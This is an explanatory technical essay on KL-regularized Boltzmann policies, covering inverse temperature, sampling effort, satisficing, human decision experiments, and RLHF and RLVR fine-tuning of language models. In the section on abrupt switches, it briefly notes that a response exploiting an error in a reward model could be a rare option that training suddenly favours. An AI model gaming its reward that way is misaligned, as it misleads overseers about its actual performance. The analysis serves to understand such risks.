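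The maximum free energy, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln Z$, is also called the certainty equivalent because it is the sure reward the agent would accept in place of making the decision, taking into account the penalty for deliberating. Like the value of a point in a decision tree, it rises from the lowest reward to the highest as $\alpha$ goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, and it equals the prior average at $\alpha=0$. Its slope is $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/\alpha^2$, which is never negative. In the example, it rises from 0.07 at $\alpha=-1$ through 0.11, 0.20 and 0.64 to 1.54 at $\alpha=10$. For negative $\alpha$, it coincides with entropic risk, a standard way of valuing gambles cautiously. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives it for planners that guard against errors in their model of the environment.

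The certainty equivalent approaches its limit much more slowly than the expected reward does. At $\alpha=10$ the agent gets practically the full reward of 2, but the KL penalty of 4.6 nats, weighted by $1/\alpha=0.1$, reduces the certainty equivalent to 1.54. Expected reward comes within 0.01 of the maximum at $\alpha=6.8$, while the certainty equivalent does so only at $\alpha=460$. An agent can therefore behave almost exactly like a maximizer long before the penalty on deliberation becomes negligible.

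How quickly behaviour itself approaches maximization depends on the gap between the best option and the next best. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, show that the shortfall in expected reward eventually shrinks like $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is that gap. In the three-response example, the shortfall is close to $9e^{-\alpha}$. When there is no gap, behaviour approaches maximization much more slowly. For a reward that varies smoothly with one continuous quantity and has an ordinary rounded peak, the variance formula in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* implies a shortfall of about $1/(2\alpha)$, so halving it requires doubling $\alpha$. Language models have a finite set of responses, but so many of them may earn nearly the same reward that this slower rate could describe the models better.

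*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) simulates a learning algorithm that chooses a million times among five options, with an even prior and random rewards between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=2$ the learned policy stayed close to the prior, and as $\alpha$ rose to 10 and then 50 it moved towards always choosing the best option. With rewards on this scale, $\alpha$ has to be large to strongly favour the best option over close alternatives. According to the formula, an option that is worse than the best by 0.1 is still 82% as likely to be chosen as the best one at $\alpha=2$, 37% as likely at $\alpha=10$, and 0.7% as likely at $\alpha=50$.

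### Abrupt switches to rare options

In the three-response example the change from mostly poor to mostly excellent takes place over a fairly wide range of $\alpha$. It can be far more sudden. Suppose that one response in a million earns one extra unit of reward, and that all the others earn the same. The probability of the special response is then

$$P=\frac{10^{-6}\,e^{\alpha}}{1-10^{-6}+10^{-6}\,e^{\alpha}}.$$

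At $\beta=0.2$ the probability is 0.015%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 raises it to 2.2%, and halving it again to 0.05 raises it to 99.8%. Most of the change happens in a narrow band, where lowering $\beta$ by about a quarter, from 0.085 to 0.063 ($\alpha$ from 11.8 to 15.8), raises the probability from 12% to 88%.

The curve is smooth, without a true jump. Its midpoint is at $\alpha=\ln(10^6)/\Delta$, or 13.8 for $\Delta=1$, where the reward factor $e^{\alpha\Delta}$ offsets the option's rarity. The band from 12% to 88% has a width of $4/\Delta$ in $\alpha$, however rare the option is. A rarer option therefore needs a higher $\alpha$ to reach the switch, which then takes place over a narrower range of $\beta$. For a response with a prior probability of one in a trillion, the probability rises from 12% to 88% as $\beta$ falls from 0.039 to 0.034.

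The variance law implies the same behavior. Under the prior, almost every response earns the same reward, so the variance is only about one millionth and raising $\alpha$ barely increases the expected reward. Halfway through the switch, the variance is 0.25 and the expected reward rises 250,000 times as fast.

This makes it hard to predict the policy at a low $\beta$ from tests at a higher one. A thousand samples from the prior have a 0.1% chance of including the special response, and a thousand from the policy at $\beta=0.2$ have a 14% chance. The KL divergence is more informative than $\beta$ once the switch is under way, because it rises from 1.3 to 11.8 nats across the band.

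How common such switches are depends on how the prior distributes reward. If rewards under the prior follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the variance stays at 1 for every $\alpha$. Expected reward rises by $\alpha$, the divergence is $\alpha^2/2$, and there is no switch. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million options with a uniform prior and rewards between 0 and 1, where one option in ten had a reward above 0.81. Expected reward rose with diminishing returns because good options were easy to find. A sudden switch needs a rare group of options that is clearly better than everything else, with little in between. Both a response that exploits an error in a reward model and the correct answer to a hard mathematical problem could fit that description.

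All of this describes the exact Boltzmann policy, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. If a model wrote one response to each of the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, it would have about a 3% chance of producing a one-in-a-million response at least once. Training may therefore miss a switch that the formula predicts.

### The formula in a trained language model

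Song and Zhu tested the Boltzmann formula on two small planning tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters, to choose the next step of a plan. One task had eight safety tests to put in order, and the other had twelve checkpoints in a physics calculation. There were few enough options that they could estimate the choice probabilities directly by drawing 4,096 samples from each starting point.

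Training ran for eight rounds, and after each round the researchers made the current model the new reference. If every round reached its optimum, each would multiply an option's weight by another factor of $e^{U/\beta}$, so the inverse temperatures would add. Eight rounds at $\beta=0.375$ should then have the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.047$.

The formula predicts how much each choice probability should change using only the initial probabilities and the rewards. These predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the first task and 0.89 in the second. Mean reward rose in both tasks, but entropy fell only in the later rounds, much as in the three-response example. Reward also rose and entropy fell in the first task with a smaller Qwen model and with Gemma-4-E4B, a model from another family.

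Despite this agreement, the models moved less than the nominal $\beta$ implies. Song and Zhu fitted one correction factor per task and found that the effective $\beta$ was 3.04 times the nominal one in the first task and 3.45 times in the second. After eight rounds the models behaved as if $\beta$ had been about 0.14 and 0.16 instead of 0.047, which Song and Zhu attribute to the finite number of training updates. Their experiment supports the formula as a description of which choices gain and which lose. It also shows that one cannot infer a trained policy's inverse temperature from the training configuration, even in a task with a dozen options. The experiment had too few options to test the one-in-a-million case.

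### High rationality or high stakes

Ortega and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as the agent's degree of rationality. But an observer can infer only the product of $\alpha$ and the rewards from the agent's choices, as in the two-reply example. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 and halving $\alpha$ to 0.5 leaves the probabilities of the three responses at 74%, 20% and 6%.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a paper on inferring players' goals from their moves, notes that an observer cannot tell a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. For example, someone who picks the better of two restaurants 73% of the time may be choosing carelessly when the choice matters to them, or carefully when it barely does.

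Ortega and Braun's rule for changing $\alpha$ and the utilities together preserves both the choice probabilities and the certainty equivalent, so asking the agent how much it values the decision doesn't separate $\alpha$ from the utilities. In the example, changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 and the utilities to $-0.20$, 1.80 and 3.80 gives the same probabilities and the same value of 0.20.

Separating the two factors requires fixing one of them in advance. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers how much weight a user gives to each of several rewards, requires the weights to sum to one. The temperature then has a definite value, provided the user's choices vary the rewards enough. Fixing $\alpha$ also works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if the inverse temperature and the base policy are both known, a Boltzmann policy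 determines the reward function except for certain changes that do not affect behaviour. In a one-step decision, the only such change is adding a constant to every reward.

Pitis points out that in RLHF, too, the scale of the learned reward and the KL coefficient matter only through their ratio. Searching over both is therefore redundant, and a claim about the right temperature is "vacuous" until someone has fixed the reward scale. Two laboratories that both use $\beta=0.1$ may have optimized their models for reward to different degrees, because their reward scales may differ.

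A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula has a scale, because a lead of one point means that people prefer the response 73% of the time. On this scale, a policy trained with $\alpha=1$ chooses between two responses that are equally likely under the prior in the same proportions as people do. At $\beta=0.1$ ($\alpha=10$), a one-point lead multiplies the odds by 22,000, so the policy is far more decisive than the people whose judgements it learned from. But the scale also depends on the labelers. If they choose more erratically, the fitted rewards lie closer together, and the same $\beta$ moves the policy less. The KL divergence avoids this problem because it depends only on the trained policy and the prior, and rescaling the reward and $\beta$ together leaves it unchanged.

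### Good performance at an inverse temperature of zero

Even with the reward scale fixed, $\alpha$ is a poor measure of how well an agent performs. A second model with the same three responses and rewards might start out giving the excellent response 90% of the time and the poor one 1% of the time. At $\alpha=0$, with no deliberation, its expected reward is 1.89. The first model reaches that reward only at $\alpha=4.5$, after moving 4.0 nats from its prior. Its policy is then identical to the second model's at $\alpha=0$, so their responses alone give no reason to call one more rational than the other.

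In the extreme case, the prior puts all its probability on the best option. Ortega and colleagues note that such an agent examines only that option. It performs perfectly at every value of $\alpha$, and since the variance of its reward is zero, raising $\alpha$ has no effect. A chess grandmaster who plays a strong move at a glance is close to this case, while a beginner can think for an hour and still play a worse move. $\alpha$ controls how far the agent improves on its prior, and the improvement available depends on that prior.

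Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, therefore optimize the prior as well as the policies. Their agent faces many situations and has a single prior for all of them. The best prior is the average of the agent's final policies, weighted by how often each situation occurs. There is no closed formula for the prior and the policies together, but one can find them by computing the policies from the prior, then the prior from the policies, and repeating until neither changes.

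Suppose a model should give a short reply in 90% of conversations and a long one in the rest, and it always chooses correctly. Starting from an even split, this takes $\ln 2=0.693$ nats in every conversation. If the model instead starts with a 90% chance of giving the short reply, the average falls to 0.325 nats, because its starting policy is already close to the correct choice in most conversations. Under the same limit on information, a model that starts at 90% could choose correctly more often than one that starts from an even split.

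The prior can also cap performance. If the reference model assigns the best response a probability of one in $10^{12}$, then at $\alpha=10$ the policy will still almost never produce it unless its reward is more than two points higher than that of the usual responses. If the reference model assigns it zero probability, the policy will not produce it at any value of $\alpha$.

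## Whether KL divergence measures the effort of deciding

KL divergence measures effort only if it predicts how much work some actual procedure takes to get from the prior to the new policy. Ortega and colleagues offer such a procedure, and it is the best argument for treating the divergence as a measure of processing effort.

### A sampler that produces the Boltzmann policy

The procedure is a form of rejection sampling, a standard way of drawing from one distribution with the help of draws from another. The agent draws an option $x$ from its prior, looks up its utility, and accepts it with probability

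$$A(x)=e^{\alpha[U(x)-U^*]},$$

where $U^*$ is the highest utility that any option has. If it rejects the option it draws again, and it acts on the first one it accepts. It always accepts the best option, and it accepts an option one unit worse with probability $e^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=0$ it takes the first option that comes up.

The accepted options follow the Boltzmann policy exactly, because the probability of drawing $x$ and accepting it is $Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}/e^{\alpha U^*}$, and the divisor is the same for every option. In the example with poor, decent and excellent responses, suppose the agent draws 10,000 times from the prior at $\alpha=3$. About 9,000 of the draws are poor, and the agent accepts 22 of them. It accepts 45 of the 900 decent ones and all 100 excellent ones. Poor, decent and excellent responses therefore make up 13%, 27% and 60% of those accepted, which matches the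 Boltzmann policy.

The agent never has to compute $Z$, list its options or compare one with another, and it can examine many draws in parallel. This avoids a problem with the budget derivation, where finding the constrained optimum takes more work than plain maximization.

### Draws compared with divergence

The chance that a draw succeeds is $Z/e^{\alpha U^*}$, so the expected number of draws is

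$$\mathrm{E}[N]=\frac{e^{\alpha U^*}}{Z}.$$

For the three responses it comes to this:

| $\alpha$ | Expected draws | Log of expected draws | KL (nats) | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.80 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 60 | 4.09 | 2.49 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 100 |

If the divergence measured this agent's effort, the third and fourth columns would agree. They do so only at $\alpha=10$. For the Boltzmann policy, the divergence is $\alpha\,\mathrm{E}[U]-\ln Z$, while the logarithm of the expected draws is $\alpha U^*-\ln Z$. Subtracting one from the other gives

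$$\ln \mathrm{E}[N]=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\alpha\,(U^*-\mathrm{E}[U]).$$

The divergence falls short of the logarithm of the expected number of draws by $\alpha$ times the utility that the agent still forgoes. The expected number of draws equals the density ratio of the best option, which is the largest ratio. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over everything the agent might choose. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the divergence never overestimates this sampler's effort.

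This is consistent with the theory, because the search derivation already split the total effort into the divergence and an average effort specific to each option. The second term above is that average. The KL penalty alone therefore doesn't measure the full effort of the search.

The size of the gap depends on the problem. In Ortega and colleagues' simulation with a million options, a favourable case, the gap is about one nat, so $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ understates the number of draws by a factor of roughly three. The utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and the researchers ran the sampler 300 times at each inverse temperature. The number of options it examined rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. The formula gives about 19 draws at $\alpha=10$, for an average utility of 0.89, and about 199 at $\alpha=100$, for an average of 0.99. A maximizer would have to examine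 all million options. The sampler would need no more draws for ten million options with the same spread of utilities.

KL divergence is a much worse measure of effort when one response in a million has one extra unit of reward. At $\alpha=5$ the policy is only 0.0006 nats from the prior, but the sampler makes 148 draws. Nearly all of that work goes into rejecting ordinary responses before accepting another ordinary one. At $\alpha=13.8$, where the special response has probability one half, the sampler makes 500,000 draws, but $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 500.

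The agent also has to know $U^*$, and an agent that searches because it can't examine all its options usually won't know it. If its guess is too high, it still gets the right policy but needs more draws. Setting $U^*$ to 3 instead of 2 in the three-response example raises the number of draws at $\alpha=10$ from 100 to 2.2 million without changing the divergence. If its guess is too low, it gets the wrong policy. With $U^*$ set to 1 at $\alpha=3$, it accepts a decent response as readily as the excellent one, so the excellent response has a probability of 7% instead of 60%.

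Random search is also inefficient when there are few options. An agent that can list the three responses can find the best one with three evaluations instead of 100 draws.

### Cheaper samplers

The effort of importance sampling corresponds more closely to the divergence. The agent draws a batch of $n$ options from the prior, weights each by $e^{\alpha U(x)}$, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. It doesn't need to know $U^*$. With a large enough batch, its choices approximate the Boltzmann policy.

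*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, accurate estimates require a batch of about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$ samples. Much smaller batches give inaccurate estimates of at least some quantities, and much larger ones are unnecessary. This is probably the best mathematical reason for connecting the divergence with effort, since it gives both a lower and an upper bound on the number of samples needed.

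The condition is that the logarithm of the density ratio stays close to its average over the options that the new policy produces. If it typically varies by $s$ nats, the theorem gives the required number of draws only to within a factor of $e$ raised to some multiple of $s$. In the three-response example at $\alpha=3$, the logarithm ranges from $-1.9$ to 4.1, so the theorem is of little use. It gives about 12 draws, but 12 draws contain an excellent response only 11% of the time, so no reweighting of them could produce one 60% of the time. A stricter standard of accuracy also raises the number. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) ties the sample size for ordinary squared-error guarantees to the chi-square divergence, which is about 36 in this example. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the chi-square divergence plus one is never less than $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$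 and can be larger by any amount.

The condition does hold for decisions with many small independent parts, and Chatterjee and Diaconis use coin tosses as their first example. Suppose a model writes 100 unrelated replies, and the probability that each is short should rise from 50% to 90%. The total divergence is 36.8 nats. If all 100 replies are drawn at once, importance sampling needs about $10^{16}$ draws, give or take a few factors of ten, and rejection sampling needs $1.8^{100}$, or $3\times10^{25}$. But the replies are independent, so the model can draw them one at a time. Rejection sampling then needs 1.8 draws per reply on average, or 180 in all.

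The divergence is 36.8 nats whichever method the model uses. It predicts the number of draws only for an agent that can't break its decision into parts, and most of the skill in solving hard problems is finding such parts. Whether a trained network needs a comparable amount of computation is a separate question.

### People under time pressure

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the theory on 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles around a central pattern. The participant had to colour three central circles so that every patch matched the centre in at least one circle, and only one of the eight possible colourings worked. After 90 practice trials of 10 seconds each, participants did 285 trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They didn't know in advance how long a trial would last, which fits the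 theory, in which an agent has to act when its resources run out.

Ortega and Stocker fitted each person's choices with a set of utilities per puzzle and one inverse temperature per duration. The fitted choice probabilities differed from the observed ones by an average KL divergence of 0.035 bits. A version of the formula without a prior fitted worse, at 0.050 bits. With less time, people fell back on favourite answers, such as the solution that had been right most often or a uniform colour.

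This is good evidence that habitual answers matter, and matter more under pressure, but weaker evidence for the KL cost in particular. Ortega and Stocker compared the model only with the formula without a prior, and they inferred the utilities from the same choices they then used the model to explain. They also took each person's prior to be the average of that person's choices over the test trials, rather than observing what people do with no time to think.

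The fitted inverse temperature rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed. Ortega and Braun had found a different relation for diffusion-to-bound models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one of two options until it reaches a threshold. These models also yield Boltzmann choice probabilities, but their inverse temperature is proportional to the decision time. The relations may differ because a deadline, rather than a threshold, ended deliberation in the puzzles.

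### A prior fitted to the agent's situations

The average of an agent's choices is also the best prior for it to have, as Gottwald and Braun showed for agents that face many situations. Let situation $s$ occur with probability $p(s)$, let $P_s$ be the policy there, and let $\bar P$ be the average policy. For any prior $Q$,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,\bar P)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\,\|\,Q).$$

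The last term is the penalty for starting from the wrong prior, and it disappears when $Q=\bar P$. The term before it is the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the action depends on the situation. For the model that should reply briefly in 90% of conversations, the KL divergence from an even prior is 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is mutual information and 0.368 is the penalty for the wrong prior.

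With an optimized prior, the KL term therefore penalizes the agent for telling situations apart, rather than for departing from its habits as it does with a fixed prior. An agent that always takes the same action then incurs no penalty, whichever action it is.

Tim Genewein, Daniel Braun and colleagues used this cost in 2015 to explain abstraction, the habit of treating different situations as if they were the same. Consider a doctor who sees four equally common infections, two bacterial and two viral. Each has its own drug, which always cures it and does nothing for the others. There is also a broad antibiotic that cures either bacterial infection 80% of the time, and a broad antiviral that does the same for the viral ones. If a cure is worth 1, the doctor could follow one of these policies:

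| Policy | Expected utility | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The specific drug for each infection | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| A broad drug for each type | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| The same broad drug for everyone | 0.4 | 0 |

Of these, the second has the highest free energy when $\alpha$ is between about 1.7 and 3.5. The doctor then works with two categories instead of four, because the finer distinction doesn't add enough utility to offset the larger KL penalty. The specific drugs have a prior probability of zero, so the doctor doesn't consider them. If $\alpha$ rises above 3.5, the finer distinction becomes worthwhile again.

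### Experiments on the Shannon cost

Mutual information is also the standard cost in Sims's theory of rational inattention, where it measures how much a person learns about the state of the world before acting. Economists call a cost proportional to mutual information the Shannon cost. They have tested it much more severely than anyone has tested the free energy on puzzles.

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students a screen with 100 red and blue balls. The payoff of each action depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could be right every time, though very few did.

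One of the four experiments, with 28 students, supports an optimized prior over a fixed one. Students could take a guaranteed 50 points or choose a risky option that gave slightly more than 50 if 51 balls were red and clearly less if 49 were. Some rounds added a third option, which gave 100 points for 49 red balls and none for 51. When 51 balls were red, students chose the risky option 28% of the time without the third option and 56% of the time with it. The third option made it worth finding out how many balls were red, and students who found out that there were 51 then preferred the risky option. An agent with a fixed prior and a fixed inverse temperature can't behave this way, because adding an option only takes probability away from the others.

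Another experiment, with 52 students, varied the reward for telling 49 red balls from 51. The Shannon cost implies that the log-odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to the reward. The students were right 67% of the time for 5 points and 75% of the time for 95 points. A single agent who was right 67% of the time for 5 points should make only about one mistake in 700,000 answers for 95 points. Averages over different people can mislead here, but the individual results show the same pattern. In 221 comparisons between reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted in 66 and significantly more quickly in 8. Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, reported the same weak response to incentives.

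The students did not have a fixed information budget either, since their accuracy rose with the reward. An agent with their average accuracy would use about 0.06 nats per answer at the lowest reward and 0.13 at the highest. Its information use would roughly double while the stakes rose nineteenfold, which is between what a fixed budget and a fixed $\alpha$ would predict, but closer to the fixed budget.

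The clearest failure of the Shannon cost is that it ignores how hard similar states are to tell apart. In an experiment with 23 students, the number of red balls varied around 50, and the students earned \$10 for correctly saying which side of 50 it was on. The Shannon cost predicts the same error rate for 51 balls as for 60, because both call for the same answer. But accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball further from 50. This result bears directly on the derivation of the KL cost from search, whose first requirement was that the cost depend only on probabilities and not on what the options are.

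Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, trace the problem to a symmetry in mutual information, which makes any two equally likely states equally hard to tell apart. They propose costs that are higher for distinguishing similar states, with mutual information as a special case. A cost of this kind, combined with a more flexible response to incentives, also fits Dean and Neligh's data better.

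*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) raises a different objection, that mutual information with the action can miss what the agent had to learn to choose it. Suppose someone must say whether two hidden coins match. The answer carries one bit of information about the pair and none about either coin alone, yet the person must look at both coins to get it.

Defenders of the information cost can cite several results. Dean and Neligh's own reward experiment supports the broader idea that people weigh the value of attention against some cost, since 81% of the students showed no significant violation of that idea. Their experiment on changing prior probabilities partially supported the Shannon cost, and they report that Sandro Ambuehl and colleagues confirmed two of its other implications in a market experiment.

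One could also object that counting coloured balls tests eyesight more than deliberation. Hébert and Woodford partly answer this with a classic experiment in which people see a two-digit number and quickly say whether it is above or below 65. They are slower and make more mistakes when the number is close to 65, even though the digits are easy to read. Still, none of these tasks involves searching a huge set of options whose utilities are easy to check, which is the situation the rejection sampler describes.

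Another defence derives the cost from the process of gathering evidence. Hébert and Woodford show in *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling* that a person who gathers evidence gradually, and stops at the best moment, can behave exactly as if their information cost were mutual information. But the same kind of process can also produce other costs, including one that Hébert and Woodford propose.

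The mathematical case for mutual information comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. According to a theorem stated in lecture slides from Columbia University, mutual information is the lowest rate of information that keeps the average loss below a given level. The theorem holds in the limit where someone encodes an unlimited number of decisions together, so a person who makes one decision at a time may need more information. This agrees with Gottwald and Braun's suggestion that the KL cost is a minimum. The actual effort would then depend on how the agent decides.

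## Soft maximization compared with satisficing

Ortega and colleagues describe their agent as satisficing and call $U^*$, the utility against which the rejection sampler compares each option, the agent's aspiration level. The description fits in one respect, since the agent evaluates each option separately.

Herbert Simon's satisficer accepts every option whose utility is at least a threshold $t$ and rejects the rest. The rejection sampler, with $U^*$ set to the highest available utility, accepts the best option with certainty and any other option with probability below 1. In the example with poor, decent and excellent responses (rewards 0, 1 and 2), a satisficer with a threshold of 1 accepts every decent response and no poor ones, whereas the sampler at $\alpha=3$ rejects most decent responses and accepts a few poor ones.

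Setting $U^*$ below the maximum would bring the sampler closer to Simon's agent, and only this setting would give it an aspiration level in his sense. The acceptance probability cannot exceed one, so the sampler would accept every option with a reward of at least $U^*$. The accepted options would follow the Boltzmann policy for a capped reward, $\min(U(x),U^*)$, which treats all rewards above the cap as equal. But Ortega and colleagues do not permit a lower $U^*$, because it violates the assumptions of their search model.

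### How far the average falls short of the best

Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, proved that a Boltzmann policy meets a version of epsilon-optimality, the standard that accepts anything within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $x^*$ is the best option and $U^*$ its reward, then

$$\mathrm{E}[U]\ \ge\ U^*-\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{Q(x^*)}.$$

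The proof is short. The certainty equivalent, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln Z$, equals expected reward minus $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/\alpha$. Since the divergence is never negative, expected reward is at least $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln Z$. And since $Z$ is a sum of positive terms, it is at least as large as any one of them, including $Q(x^*)e^{\alpha U^*}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{E}[U]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln Z\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(Q(x^*)\,e^{\alpha U^*}\right)=U^*-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{Q(x^*)}.$$

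With $M$ equally likely options, $\varepsilon$ is $\ln M/\alpha$, which is 0.14 for a million options at $\alpha=100$. In the simulation with those values and rewards between 0 and 1, the actual shortfall was about 0.01, so the bound is correct but loose.

The bound applies to the average reward, not to each decision. Braun and Ortega conclude that once $\alpha$ reaches $\ln M/\varepsilon$, "any decision taken" is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, but this does not follow. In the model with a short reply worth 1 and a long reply worth 0, equally likely at the start, setting $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives $\alpha=\ln 2/0.5=1.39$. At that value the model still gives the long reply 20% of the time, and that reply falls short of the best reward by 1, which is twice $\varepsilon$. The average shortfall is 0.2, which is within the bound.

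When the best response is very improbable under the prior, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Suppose the best response has 300 tokens and the reference model gives each one a probability of $1/e$ (about 37%). Then $\ln(1/Q(x^*))$ is 300, and at $\alpha=10$ the theorem guarantees only that the average reward is within 30 of the maximum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound rules out nothing unless $\alpha$ exceeds 300.

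Replacing the single best response with a group of good ones in the same proof gives a more useful bound. If a response drawn from the prior earns at least $t$ with probability $Q(U\ge t)$, the policy's expected reward is at least $t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{Q(U\ge t)}$. For example, if that probability is $1/100$ and $\alpha=10$, the expected reward is at least $t-0.46$, regardless of response length.

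Braun and Ortega also prove a tighter bound for equally likely options whose rewards are all at least one unit apart. The shortfall is at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times the range of rewards. For eleven options with rewards from 0 to 10, this bound is 0.50 at $\alpha=3$, compared with 0.80 from the general theorem, and the ratio between the two bounds grows quickly as $\alpha$ rises.

In another of their theorems, an opponent removes some options after the agent has fixed its policy, and the agent draws from the rest. A Boltzmann policy restricted to the remaining options is the Boltzmann policy for the restricted prior, so the same bound holds relative to the best remaining option. If the opponent removes the excellent response at $\alpha=3$, the agent gives the decent one 67% of the time. A maximizer that had put all its probability on the excellent response would be left with no policy, as would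 a satisficer if the opponent removed every option above its threshold.

The Boltzmann agent copes because its probabilities reflect the reward of every option. This also distinguishes it from a satisficer, which has no preference among acceptable options, whereas a Boltzmann policy favours more reward at every level. With a threshold of 1, the satisficer gives decent and excellent responses in the prior's ratio of nine to one. At $\alpha=3$, the Boltzmann policy gives the excellent response more than twice as often as the decent one. An observer who knows the prior can therefore tell the two agents apart by checking whether deliberation changes the relative frequency of two acceptable options with different rewards.

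### Two ways of staying close to the prior

The satisficer and the Boltzmann policy are each the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the prior among those that meet a certain requirement.

For the satisficer, the requirement is a reward of at least $t$ with certainty. Let $A$ be the set of options that earn at least $t$, and let $Q_A$ be the prior restricted to $A$ and rescaled. For any policy that never leaves $A$,

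$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\frac{1}{Q(A)}+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_A).$$

The term $\ln(1/Q(A))$ does not depend on the policy, and the remaining divergence is zero only when $P=Q_A$. The closest policy is therefore the prior restricted to acceptable options. An agent follows this policy if it draws from the prior until an option passes its threshold.

For the Boltzmann policy, the requirement is an average reward of $m$. Choose $\alpha$ so that the Boltzmann policy $P^*$ has this average. Then for any policy with the same average,

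$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\alpha m-\ln Z+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*),$$

and the closest one is $P^*$. Ortega and colleagues describe this as a projection of the prior onto the set of policies with a given expected utility.

The table compares the resulting policies for the three responses. The last two rows use a reward capped at 1, so the excellent response counts for no more than the decent one. The expected-reward column still uses the original values.

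| Policy | Poor | Decent | Excellent | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Boltzmann, $\alpha=2.4$ | 29% | 32% | 39% | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| Boltzmann, reward capped at 1, $\alpha=3$ | 31% | 62% | 7% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Boltzmann, reward capped at 1, $\alpha=10$ | 0.04% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 2.30 |

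At $\alpha=2.4$ the Boltzmann policy earns the same average reward as the satisficer with a third less divergence. But the satisficer never gives a poor response, whereas the Boltzmann policy gives one 29% of the time and makes up for it with excellent responses. A developer who cares about average reward would choose the Boltzmann policy, and one who cannot tolerate a poor response would choose the satisficer.

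With the capped reward, the policy is proportional to $Q(x)e^{\alpha\min(U(x),t)}$. All options with utility at or above $t$ get the same reward, so they keep their prior proportions at every $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of every other option goes to zero, and the limit is exactly the satisficer. Raising $\alpha$ therefore shifts probability toward options that meet the threshold without favoring those that exceed it by more. How strongly an agent maximizes depends on the shape of its reward as well as on $\alpha$.

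The KL term matters even in this limit. A plain maximizer of the capped reward could choose any acceptable option, including the one least likely under the prior. With any KL penalty, however small, the policy chooses among the acceptable options in proportion to their prior probabilities.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

RLVR often uses a reward of this capped kind, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model answers correctly with probability $c$, the Boltzmann policy does so with probability

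$$\frac{c\,e^{\alpha}}{1-c+c\,e^{\alpha}},$$

which means that the odds of a correct answer are $e^\alpha$ times what they were. At $\alpha=3$ this factor is about 20. A success rate of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and the new odds of about 1.06 to 1 make it 51%. The same $\alpha$ raises a success rate of 50% to 95% but one of 0.1% only to 2%.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that the probability of every correct answer grows by the same factor, $e^\alpha/(1-c+c\,e^\alpha)$. In the 5% case, this factor is 10.3 at $\alpha=3$, while every wrong answer becomes about half as likely. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the factor approaches $1/c$, or 20, and the policy becomes the prior conditioned on being correct, which has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the prior. The epsilon-optimality theorem is of little help here because it guarantees a success rate of only 0.1% when applied to the group of correct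 answers at $\alpha=3$.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that without a KL penalty, the RLVR objective depends only on the total probability of correct answers. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among many correct answers, and the algorithm determines which of them training produces. With the penalty, there is a single best policy, which keeps the correct answers in the same relative proportions as in the prior.

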